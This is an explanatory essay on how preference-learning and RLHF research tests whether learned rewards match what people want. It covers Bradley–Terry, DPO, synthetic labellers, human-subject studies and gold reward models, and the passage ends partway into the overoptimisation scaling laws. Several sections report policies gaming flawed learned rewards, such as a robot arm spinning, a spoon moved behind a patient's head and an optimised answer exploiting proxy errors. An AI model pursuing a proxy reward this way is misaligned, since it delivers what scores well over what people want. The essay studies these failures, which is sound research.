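# How preference learning papers test whether they have recovered what people want

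## How preference learning works and why its target cannot be observed

Preference learning is a family of methods for training AI systems on people's choices between outputs. A person reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one. Developers collect many such choices and train a system to produce the kind of answer people pick. For large language models, the programs behind chatbots, the usual version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) credits RLHF with a central role in landmark models such as InstructGPT.

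Preference learning is appealing because people can often recognise a good result that they could neither produce nor write a formula for. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about an hour of people's comparisons between short video clips. It is unclear how anyone would write a formula to score a backflip.

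Developers hope to recover the target preference, which is what the person wants, as distinct from the label the person gives when asked. Researchers see only the labels and have to infer the target from them, so they cannot test a new method by comparing the preference it learns with the real one. They test against a stand-in instead, and the value of the test depends on the stand-in.

### The pipeline

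Preference learning uses preference pairs, each consisting of two outputs for the same prompt and a label showing which was preferred. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another answered that it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and added that such positions change and the user should check recent sources. The user preferred the Ramaphosa answer. The label records that choice but not the reason for it, which may have been that the answer was right, cautious, or longer.

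Developers next fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number. They usually start from a pretrained language model, remove its last layer and put in one that produces a score. To connect scores with choices they need an assumption about how people choose, and the standard one is the Bradley–Terry model. It makes the chance of preferring output $A$ to output $B$, for prompt $x$, a logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

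$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points gives the chance that one beats the other. Training then looks for the reward function that makes the recorded labels most probable. In practice this means minimising the average of the following loss, where $y_w$ is the winning output and $y_l$ the losing one:

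$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose a reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 2 and the Zuma answer 1. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts that 73 people in 100 would choose Ramaphosa. The user chose Ramaphosa, so the loss on this pair is $-\ln 0.73$, or about 0.31. If the user had chosen Zuma, the loss would have been about 1.31. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the total loss, widening the gap when a label agrees with the scores and narrowing it when a label disagrees. If 100 people compared these two answers and 73 chose Ramaphosa, the loss would be lowest at a gap of almost exactly 1. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same loss as 2 and 1.

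The policy is the model that produces the outputs. One way to improve it is reinforcement learning, in which developers train the policy to earn a high reward but charge it for drifting:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, which measures (in nats) how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from its starting point $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The objective includes this penalty because the reward model is reliable only on outputs like those in its training pairs. A simpler option, best-of-n, leaves the policy unchanged, draws $n$ outputs from it, and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest.

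Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without a separate reward model. The penalised objective has a known solution, in which the best policy is the starting policy reweighted by the exponential of the reward:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one, and it is very expensive to compute. But if one solves the equation for the reward, $Z(x)$ appears as an added term that depends only on the prompt, and it cancels as soon as one subtracts the reward of one output from that of another. That leaves a loss in terms of the policy alone:

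$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) therefore still fits a Bradley–Terry reward, but expresses it through the policy's own probabilities. Any problem with the Bradley–Terry assumption also affects DPO.

The exponential magnifies reward differences when $\beta$ is small. Suppose the starting policy produces two answers equally often and their rewards differ by 1. The best policy favours the higher-scoring answer by about 2.7 to 1 at $\beta = 1$, and by about 22,000 to 1 at $\beta = 0.1$. A modest error in the reward can therefore make the policy almost certain to give the worse answer. With enough optimisation, the learned score keeps rising while true quality falls, which researchers call overoptimisation.

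### Four links

Preference learning starts with a target preference, which is what a person wants. The person gives a label when asked to compare two outputs. Researchers learn a reward from many such labels, then optimise that reward to produce a policy. Error can enter at each step.

In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) treat a label the way survey researchers treat an answer, as a hidden true value plus error. They divide the error into parts due to the item's difficulty, the annotator's consistent habits, and temporary conditions such as fatigue, which can lead the same person to label the same item differently a second time. For some tasks, they allow the true value to differ between annotators.

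Christiano and colleagues had to evaluate their method in two ways. When a task had a known reward function, they measured how much reward the trained agent earned. When it did not, they described the goal in words and had a person judge the agent's behaviour. The first kind of task gives the cleanest evidence but doesn't need preference learning. They remark that the method would be practically useful for the second kind.

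*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether lawyers assess legal work better by scoring it against a checklist or by comparing two pieces. The researchers faced the same problem: they found no standard of quality independent of both methods, since each method is itself a definition of quality. They therefore prompted a language model to write at three levels of quality and checked which method recovered the intended order.

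The main validation strategies differ in which part of the chain they replace and which part they test.

| Strategy | Place in the chain |
|---|---|
| Reward fixed in advance | Replaces the target preference with a known function, then tests the learned reward or the policy against it |
| Gold reward model | Replaces the person with a fixed model that labels the training pairs and also scores the result |
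| Simulated annotators | Replace the step from target preference to label with a program or a prompted language model |
| Human labels held back from training | Test the step from label to learned reward |
| Language-model judge | Tests the policy, with a model in place of the person who would judge it |
| Injected bias | Plants a known distortion in the data or the model and tests whether a method finds or resists it |

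None of these directly tests the step from what real people want to the labels they give, because that would require observing what they want.

### What choices leave open

Even if researchers had unlimited labels and knew exactly how often people choose each output over every other, they would still not know the reward.

The mildest gap is the one in the worked example, where rewards of 12 and 11 fit as well as 2 and 1. Adding a constant to the reward of every output for a prompt does not change the differences between outputs, so it does not change the choices, even if the constant varies from prompt to prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt give the same choice probabilities and the same optimal policy. The optimal policy is the same because a policy divides its probability among the possible outputs for one prompt, and a bonus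 that every output receives does not affect the division. This ambiguity is therefore harmless for training, but it can mislead anyone who compares raw scores across prompts, because the difference between a 12 on one prompt and a 3 on another may come entirely from an arbitrary offset.

A much worse gap is that behaviour alone does not determine even the sign of a preference, meaning whether the person wants something or wants to avoid it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) describes a person as a pair: a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which represents how the person turns wants into actions, including any biases. An observer sees only the behaviour $p(R)$. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward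 and outputs that behaviour.

Their most troubling case is the mirror image. Someone who perfectly maximises $R$ and someone who perfectly minimises $-R$ do exactly the same things. Armstrong and Mindermann work with agents acting in an environment, but choosing between two answers is just the one-step case, and the Bradley–Terry formula shows the same symmetry. Take a labeller whose rewards are $-r$ and who tends to pick whichever answer is worse by those rewards. The chance that this labeller picks $A$ is

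$$\sigma\big(-[(-r(x,A)) - (-r(x,B))]\big) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big)$$

which is the chance for an ordinary labeller with rewards $r$. The PRISM user may have wanted a correct answer and picked it. Or the user wanted a false answer and reliably picks against their own wishes. No further labels could separate these two people, and a system that maximised the second person's reward would answer "Jacob Zuma".

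A preference for simple explanations barely favours the sensible reading of a person's behaviour over its absurd mirror image, in which the person wants the opposite and always acts against their own wants. Armstrong and Mindermann treat an explanation as a pair, made up of what the person wants and how they choose actions, and measure its simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Flipping the signs of both parts produces the mirror image and adds almost nothing to the program. Armstrong and Mindermann also construct other absurd pairs that are about as simple as any explanation can be, such as one in which the person wants nothing and acts by rote.

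They also argue that the reading a reasonable observer would endorse is more complex than these absurd ones. This argument is weaker, and they present it as a conjecture with mostly qualitative support. Human biases are complicated, but a complicated explanation can still be the shortest one that generates the behaviour, so complexity alone does not count against the sensible reading. This objection does not affect the sign flip, which does not depend on how complex people are.

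When different accounts of a person's preferences fit the observations equally well, choosing between them requires an assumption that doesn't come from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a normative assumption: a belief about what people are likely to want, or about what counts as approximately rational behaviour. Preference learning assumes that people tend to choose what they like better, and the Bradley–Terry formula builds this in through the sign of the difference between two options' scores. That assumption is very modest and hard to dispute, but there are other ambiguities to resolve, and for some of these the right assumption is not obvious.

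Length is the standard example. Write $q$ for everything about an answer that matters to the person apart from length, $\ell$ for its length, and suppose people choose like this:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(q_A - q_B + \lambda(\ell_A - \ell_B)\big)$$

If $\lambda$ is positive, longer answers win more often than their other merits would explain. Two explanations would produce the same labels. People may want longer answers, in which case the length term belongs in the target preference, or length may impress them while they judge but not benefit them afterwards, in which case it is an error in the label.

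A separate, more ordinary statistical problem is that longer answers often contain more information. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that when two features always occur together, no analysis can separate their effects. Researchers can solve this problem by writing answers that vary in length but match in everything else, which lets them estimate $\lambda$. But they cannot learn from this experiment whether $\lambda$ is something to satisfy or something to remove.

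The report on *compar:IA* (2026), a French government website that collects people's preferences between chatbots, describes the pull of longer, more confident and more emoji-laden answers as hard to separate from real preference. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes a way to remove the effect of length from a reward model, but acknowledges that people often favour detail and sometimes ask for it. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), earlier work by Bu and colleagues found that two such corrections lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favour the longer answer. This could mean that people wanted the longer answers, or that the corrections worked, because failure is measured as disagreement with annotators. If length sways annotators, a successful correction would be expected to disagree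 with them more often on these prompts, unless the prompt itself asked for a long answer.

### Which ambiguities reach the policy

Some ambiguity is therefore harmless and some is not. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general way to tell. Let $f(R)$ be the data that a reward function $R$ would produce, in unlimited quantity, and let $g(R)$ be whatever one wants to compute from the reward, such as an optimal policy. The data suffice for the purpose if any two rewards that give the same data also give the same result:

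$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

The prompt-dependent constant passes this test. A flipped sign would fail it badly, but Skalse and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the learning algorithm uses the correct model of how people choose.

Given that assumption, comparisons are quite informative. Skalse and colleagues study agents that act over many steps, with people comparing stretches of behaviour. If people choose with Bradley–Terry noise and may compare stretches of any length, unlimited data would determine the reward everywhere except on transitions that cannot happen. If people compare only complete runs, the data leave some uncertainty about how early or late in a run the reward arrives, but this does not affect which policy is best.

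Noise in people's choices makes it possible to infer the size of the reward gap between two options as well as their order. A perfectly consistent chooser would always pick the better option, whether the gap was 1 or 100. A noisy chooser picks it more often as the gap grows, for example 73% of the time at one gap and 99% at a larger one. Sizes matter when outcomes are uncertain, because a ranking of $A$ above $B$ above $C$ is not enough to decide whether to give someone $B$ for sure or a coin-flip between $A$ and $C$. They also matter for language models, because the penalised objective trades reward against drift. Skalse and colleagues warn that the inference relies very heavily on the precise form of the noise. If people's errors follow a different pattern from the one assumed, the recovered sizes are an artefact of the formula.

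The problem is more serious when the environment changes. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for a wide class of data including expert demonstrations, a reward learned in one environment can be essentially unconstrained in another wherever the two work differently. For language models, the closest concern is outputs that nobody compared. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right, their guarantee of recovering people's choice probabilities extends only to the kinds of pair that the data cover. This limit matters because optimisation moves the policy towards outputs unlike those in the training pairs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) draws the conservative conclusion that RLHF can produce useful policies without producing a measure of anyone's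 welfare.

### What modest assumptions buy

Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result assumes nothing about how people choose. But we do know something about how people choose, and a few plausible assumptions remove much of the ambiguity. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar list conditions under which labels determine reward differences. The recorded label must be the one the person would give to that pair, every pair must have some chance of appearing, and no hidden factor may influence both which pairs a person sees and how that person chooses. Under Bradley–Terry, one can then calculate the reward gap from the choice frequencies, as with the 73 people in 100.

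Ordinary data collection can break these conditions. When users write their own prompts, medical experts ask more specialised questions and receive answers full of jargon, which they like more than other people do. A reward model trained on their labels may learn to reward jargon on medical topics, and a layperson who asks a medical question would then get the kind of answer experts prefer.

Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly when the odds of choosing one output over another equal a ratio of two positive numbers, one for each output. Groups of people can violate this condition even when every member is consistent. Suppose one person ranks $A$ over $B$ over $C$, another $B$ over $C$ over $A$, and another $C$ over $A$ over $B$. As a group, they choose $A$ over $B$ two times in three, and likewise $B$ over $C$ and $C$ over $A$. No set of scores reproduces these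 rates. If all the pairs appear equally often, the best fit gives the three outputs equal scores and predicts an even split for every pair. Pukdee and colleagues prove that training finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true choice probabilities, weighted by how often each pair appears. When the condition fails, the learned reward therefore depends partly on which comparisons the researchers collected.

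How much does a wrong assumption cost? Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, offer bad news and good news, for rewards inferred from people's actions. The bad news is that a model of human behaviour can be as close as one likes to the truth and still lead to a badly wrong reward. But the proof needs a person whose quirks fall on exactly the actions in the dataset, which is not how biases usually work. Hong and colleagues then add a condition called log-concavity. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never sends them back to vanilla. Under that condition the expected error in the reward has a ceiling proportional to the error in the human model:

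$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{true behaviour} \,\|\, \text{assumed behaviour})\big]$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the parameters of the true reward, $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred parameters, and $c$ is how strongly the condition holds. When the condition holds, a more accurate model of the human lowers the upper bound on the error in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues found that small errors in the human model did not produce large errors in the reward in small grid worlds and a moon-landing game, using simulated biases and one bias derived from real players.

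This answers the pessimists only in part. Hong and colleagues assume that the data would single out one true reward if the human model were right, so they do not address the sign flip. They also give a simple navigation problem in which log-concavity fails. Their result also depends heavily on the errors in the human model being small. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports simulations in which assuming the wrong kind of irrationality did far more damage than the irrationality itself. For instance, if an observer assumes foresight, a short-sighted agent that walks to a small nearby reward seems not to care much about a large distant one. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a worse case, in which a false belief about which options the person had pushes the inferred reward strongly towards the opposite of the true one.

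These assumptions need testing, but that is difficult because what people want still cannot be observed. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, compare rival accounts of how people judge a stretch of behaviour. In one example, a vehicle loses a point per move, gains one per coin and gains fifty for reaching a goal. People should favour one route if they judge by points collected so far, and another if they judge by how good the driver's decisions were. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also found that training people, or in some settings just rewording the question, shifted which account their choices fitted. For single answers from a language model, the rival accounts mostly coincide, so the choice between them matters less there for now. In the vehicle example, we can tell that the two accounts predict different choices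 only because we know the points, which we don't for a real user's question.

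## Tests in which the true reward is known in advance

The oldest way to test preference learning is to pick a task that already has a known reward, such as the score in a video game or a formula that rewards a simulated robot for forward speed. Researchers use this reward to label which of two short clips is better, but hide it from the learning algorithm. Afterwards they use it again to score the learned reward, or the policy trained on that reward.

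Christiano and colleagues ran this test in 2017 alongside their experiments with people. A program, which they call a synthetic oracle, picked whichever of two clips had earned more true reward, and reported a tie when the totals were equal. On eight simulated robotics tasks, they compared 700 labels from people with 350, 700 or 1,400 labels from the program. Ideally, a policy trained using these labels would earn nearly as much true reward as one trained on the true reward directly.

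Labels computed from a known reward cost almost nothing, and the final score is exact. A person's reward can't be observed, and *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) adds a practical reason to use computed labels, which is that waiting for people makes it slow to compare algorithms. But a program that always picks the better clip is more accurate than a human annotator is likely to be.

### Simulated teachers that make mistakes

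B-Pref is a shared set of tasks for comparing algorithms, with simulated teachers that err in specified ways. The basic teacher chooses between clips $A$ and $B$, each $H$ steps long, with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\big(r_t^A - r_t^B\big)\Big)$$

where $r_t$ is the true reward at step $t$. The constant $\beta$ sets how reliably the teacher picks the better clip: at zero the choices are coin flips, and at very large values the teacher is the perfect oracle. The constant $\gamma$ makes the teacher short-sighted. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the setting in B-Pref, a reward ten steps before the end of the clip counts about 35% as much as one at the last step. Other teachers reverse 10% of their answers at random, skip a pair when neither clip reaches a minimum reward, or call a tie when the totals are close. Lee and colleagues change one feature at a time,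 which lets them trace a drop in performance to its cause.

B-Pref tested two algorithms, PEBBLE and an updated version of the method from Christiano et al. (2017). Both did fairly well with teachers that gave correct labels, but often did badly with a teacher that made random mistakes and with a noisy teacher at $\beta = 1$. On four-legged walking, a hard task, teachers that skipped some pairs or marked some as ties were more useful than the perfect oracle.

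The noisy teacher follows the Bradley–Terry model, which both algorithms assume, so a wrong choice model probably does not explain the poor results with that teacher. Noise in a limited number of labels is a more likely cause. The teacher that reverses answers does not follow the model, because it gets one pair in ten wrong however obvious the answer is, whereas Bradley–Terry errors become very rare when one option is much better. Christiano and colleagues had allowed for such errors by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, but the algorithms in B-Pref make no allowance for the teacher's particular faults.

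B-Pref measures how well an algorithm performs under a given kind of error, but the researchers chose those kinds of error and their rates. It provides no evidence that people get 10% of pairs wrong, or that their mistakes are random rather than concentrated on particular kinds of clip.

### High test accuracy with a bad policy

Even perfect labels do not guarantee a good policy. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained an expert policy on the true reward for each of several simulated tasks. They then replaced its actions with random ones at rates from 0% to 100%, in steps of 20 percentage points. For their largest dataset, they took 324 runs, ranging from expert to random behaviour, formed all 52,326 possible pairs, and labelled each pair using the true reward. The test set was 1,770 pairs from 60 separate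 runs.

| Task | Test pairs ranked correctly | Success rate, policy trained on learned reward | Success rate, policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target with a robot arm | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch a patient's itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun very fast. In the feeding task, the learned reward encouraged the robot to move the spoon past the patient's mouth and behind the head. The spoon had approached from the front in most of the training runs, so moving it further back almost always brought it closer to the mouth, and the reward model learned to reward moving back. The test pairs came from the same kinds of run, so this error barely lowered the model's accuracy, but reinforcement learning then led the robot to move the spoon to places that the runs had hardly covered.

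Tien and colleagues could show that the learned reward, rather than the reinforcement learning, caused the failure. In the feeding task, the bad policy scored 277 on the learned reward and the expert scored 124, but their scores on the true reward were −27 and 129, so optimising the learned reward better would not have helped.

They also tried simulated users like those in B-Pref. Reward models trained on labels from two kinds of imperfect user, one noisy and one that skipped poor pairs, had test accuracy at least as high as those trained on perfect labels, but led to far worse policies. In a simulated running task, however, where the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the reward model trained on the largest dataset avoided the failure and correctly scored the expert above the learned policy.

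This is the best argument for tests with a known reward. A team with only human labels would have seen 97% accuracy and no sign of a problem unless someone watched the robot.

### When the labels come from the learner's own formula

A weakness of these tests is that researchers must decide how the true reward turns into labels, and often use the formula the learning algorithm assumes. Training fits the learned reward to how often each clip wins, as with the 73 people in 100 in the previous section. With enough labels and a flexible enough model, the learned reward will therefore reproduce the simulated annotator's choice probabilities on clips like those in the data, even if the formula doesn't describe how people choose.

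Recovering the true reward from synthetic labels proves little about how people choose. Suppose researchers believed that people reliably pick the worse option, like the mirror-image labeller from the previous section. They could generate labels on that belief, fit a reward on it, and recover the true reward as well as anyone using the ordinary formula. Christiano and colleagues raise a related concern about earlier work by Wilson and others, who drew their synthetic feedback from their own statistical model. They say it was unclear whether the method would work with real human feedback.

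A matched test can reveal broken code, too few labels or a reward model that is too simple, but passing it is no evidence for the choice model. B-Pref does better by including teachers that break the learner's assumptions. But all its teachers, like the labels of Tien and colleagues, start from the rewards earned within the clip, and people may judge clips in some other way.

### Partial return and regret

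Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, compare two accounts of how people judge a clip. The partial return of a clip is the sum of the rewards earned during it, and it is what most preference learning assumes people compare. Regret measures how far the behaviour in the clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable results, it is

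$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \big(\text{partial return} + V^*(\text{end})\big)$$

where $V^*$ is the most reward that the agent could still collect from a given position. Both accounts put their quantity into a logistic function, so the chance of choosing a clip rises with its partial return in one and falls with its regret in the other.

In the delivery game, a van earns the same points as the vehicle in the previous section: −1 for each move on ordinary road, +1 for a coin, and 50 for the move that reaches the destination. If the van starts six moves away, the best route loses five points and then earns 50, so $V^*(\text{start}) = 45$.

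In clip $A$ the van makes three moves straight towards the destination. It earns −3 and ends three moves away, where $V^* = 48$. Its regret is $45 - (-3 + 48) = 0$. In clip $B$ the van makes three moves in the opposite direction and lands on a coin on the last one. It earns −2 and ends nine moves away, where $V^* = 42$. Its regret is $45 - (-2 + 42) = 5$, because the six wasted moves lose 6 and the coin adds 1.

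The partial-return model predicts that people choose clip $B$ with probability $\sigma(1)$, or 73%. The regret model predicts that they choose clip $A$ with probability $\sigma(5)$, or 99%. If people chose $A$ 99% of the time, an algorithm that assumed partial return would infer that $A$ had earned five points more than $B$, when it had earned one point less. A test with labels generated from partial return would not reveal this error.

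Knox and colleagues also ran the matched version of the test, in which they fitted each model to clip labels generated with that same model. Across 100 random maps, the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often at every dataset size.

So a model can do poorly even on labels it generated itself, partly because adding the same constant to every step's reward does not change which of two equally long clips has the higher total. If each move earned +1 instead of −1, partial return would give the same labels, but the best policy would be to drive around forever. The constants in the previous section were harmless because every answer to a prompt received the constant exactly once, whereas here longer journeys receive it more often.

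This comparison measures how much could be learned from each kind of label if people followed the model perfectly. Knox and colleagues needed human subjects to find out which model people follow.

### Teaching people a reward

A programmed reward is a poor standard for labels from people who have not adopted it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* had a sequel on Atari games, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). With synthetic labels, the learned rewards generally matched the game score well. With human labels, they failed to match it in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. In Montezuma's Revenge the human labeller penalised deaths, which the game score does not, and the agent became passive. Measured by the score, that is a failure of reward learning. But the labels may have accurately recorded a dislike of dying, in which case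 the score was the wrong target. (The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the human labels, since the researchers had one run with them and chose the most successful of several runs with synthetic labels.)

Knox and colleagues dealt with this problem by teaching people the reward. They recruited subjects online and described the points in the delivery game as dollars the van gained or lost. Subjects practised on maps that each taught one or two rules and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers dropped anyone who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which costs 50 dollars, to not hitting one. That left 1,812 preferences from 50 subjects.

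The regret model fitted these choices better than the partial return model. Its average loss on held-out choices was 0.57, against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. The regret model assigned people's actual answers a probability of about 57% on (geometric) average, compared with about 54% for partial return and 50% for guessing, so neither model predicts individual choices closely.

The regret and partial return models both led to near-optimal policies with large datasets, but the regret model did so more often with small ones. The comparison included a second batch of pairs that Knox and colleagues had collected solely to improve the partial return model's results. Without that batch, the partial return model produced policies worse than random behaviour.

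Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the same kind of game to test three ways of shifting people towards a chosen preference model. The first displayed each clip's partial return or regret beside it. The second trained people to calculate one of these quantities and choose by it. The third changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret. The table reports whether people's choices then fitted the intended model better than a control group's did.

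| Intervention | People per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the quantity | 39 to 43 | Yes ($p < 0.01$) | Yes ($p < 0.01$) |
| Train people to use it | 10 | Yes ($p < 0.01$) | Yes ($p < 0.01$) |
| Train people, then switch to a new game | 10 | Yes ($p < 0.01$) | No |
| Change the question | 9 | Small ($p < 0.05$) | Not significant |

Displaying the quantity has no practical use, because it requires researchers to know the reward already. Training and rewording could be used in practice, but training is useful only if it carries over to tasks whose reward nobody has written down. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this by training people in either partial return or regret on the delivery game, then asking them about a spaceship game with different rewards. Only the training in partial return carried over. They suspect that calculating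 regret and then learning a new game wore people out, and the people trained in regret did report more trouble concentrating. Regret training also had less room to improve results, because the untrained control group already followed regret more closely than the trained group followed partial return.

When people followed a preference model more closely, the reward learned from their choices was not always better. In the delivery game, training people in partial return had this effect on their choices, yet the learned rewards led to comparatively poor policies. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the same weakness that partial return had shown on its own labels. In the spaceship game, even regret training led to better policies, though it had not measurably changed people's choices. Each group had ten people, so I would not put much weight on either result.

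By teaching subjects the reward, researchers can test how real people turn a want into a label, which a simulated teacher cannot show. But the subjects knew what every square was worth only because someone had told them, and the researchers excluded those who clearly had not learned it. People comparing two chatbot answers have no such list of values, and may be working out what they want as they read. The delivery game is good evidence that people look beyond the rewards inside a clip, but weak evidence about how faithfully labels express wants that people bring with them.

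### Known rewards in recent work

Researchers still rely on synthetic labels. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) present a method for tasks where trying out policies is expensive or dangerous. Language models produce a short list of measurable features, such as the share of a population in critical condition, and the method learns how to weigh them from preferences between imagined outcomes. They tested it on simulated lockdown policy, insulin dosing and motorway traffic. In the main experiments, they generated the labels from a known reward. They fitted labels with Bradley–Terry noise using the Bradley–Terry loss, and noiseless labels using a procedure that assumes no noise, so both tests were matched in the sense above.

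Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill scored the results with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced to compare a reward function with a person's ranking of behaviours. They replaced the person's ranking with the known reward's ranking. If there are no ties, the coefficient is the number of pairs that the two rankings order the same way, minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. For example, four runs make six pairs, so agreement on five of them gives $(5-1)/6$, or about 0.67.

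The known reward could not score imagined outcomes, so the researchers fitted a substitute to label them. They fitted it to the ranking of the same 500 runs they later used for scoring, which may make the results look better than they should. In a separate experiment, a language model supplied the labels from a written description of the goal. The researchers do not settle whether human stakeholders could judge imagined outcomes sensibly, and they propose a study with domain experts to find out.

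Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, try to test a candidate reward without knowing the true one. Their metric, the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient, needs only pairs of runs in which one is marked as preferred. They train a policy to imitate the rejected runs, then move it step by step towards the behaviour in the preferred runs. This produces a series of policies, each supposedly better than the one before. A candidate reward scores near 1 if it ranks the policies in the same order, and near −1 if it reverses the order.

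The ladder depends on the strong assumption that all the preferred runs come from one expert policy, which is optimal under the unknown reward. Wang and colleagues consider this plausible because the preferred runs are the available examples of good behaviour. I find it doubtful for ordinary preference data, because a person who prefers one of two chatbot answers has said only that it is the better of the two, and both may be poor. If the preferred runs are mediocre, the ladder leads to mediocre behaviour, and the true reward could get a lower score for ranking the steps correctly.

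Wang and colleagues tested the metric on tasks with known rewards. In a small maze with a key and a door, the true reward scored 0.98. Adding a small bonus for visiting an irrelevant square lowered the score to 0.64, and a large bonus lowered it to 0.48. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient gave all three rewards a perfect 1. The new metric made finer distinctions in this test, but the preferred runs came from an agent trained on the true reward until it reliably reached the goal, which made the expert assumption roughly true in advance.

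Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that a high score is evidence for a reward only within the range of behaviour that the runs cover. In the example of the spinning robot arm, a reward that gives a high value to spinning could still rank every policy on the ladder correctly if none of them spins.

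## Gold reward models as a substitute for human judgement

Nobody has a formula that scores answers about tenancy law the way a video game scores its players. So to test preference learning on language models against a known reward, researchers have to build the reward first. They usually take a large reward model already trained on human labels and treat its scores as the truth. This gold reward model both labels the training pairs and scores the result.

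Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced the set-up in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* to measure overoptimisation. Researchers had often seen the effect, but tracing the whole curve would have required a great many human labels.

### The experiment

Gao and colleagues used language models from OpenAI's GPT-3 series and followed these steps:

1. They took as the gold model a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), which came from the InstructGPT project.
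2. They had a policy write pairs of answers to the same prompts, scored both answers with the gold model, and always labelled the higher-scoring one as the winner. This gave 100,000 comparisons without any noise, of which they kept back 10% for testing.
3. They trained proxy reward models on the other 90,000 comparisons. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.
4. They optimised a policy, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters, against one proxy at a time, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning.
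5. They scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

They also shifted the scores so that the starting policy averages zero, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of one. A gold score of 1 is therefore one standard deviation above the starting policy's average.

One prompt was a riddle asking what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 answers, a proxy with 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model scored it 0.48. Among 100 answers, the proxy's highest-scoring one described a tornado. It scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model, so the longer search had found an answer that exploited an error in the proxy. Scores on single prompts are erratic, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves.

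### Two laws

Gao and colleagues describe the gold score as a function of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The formulas that fitted best were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and the method. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly further optimisation lowers it.

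For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on $n$:

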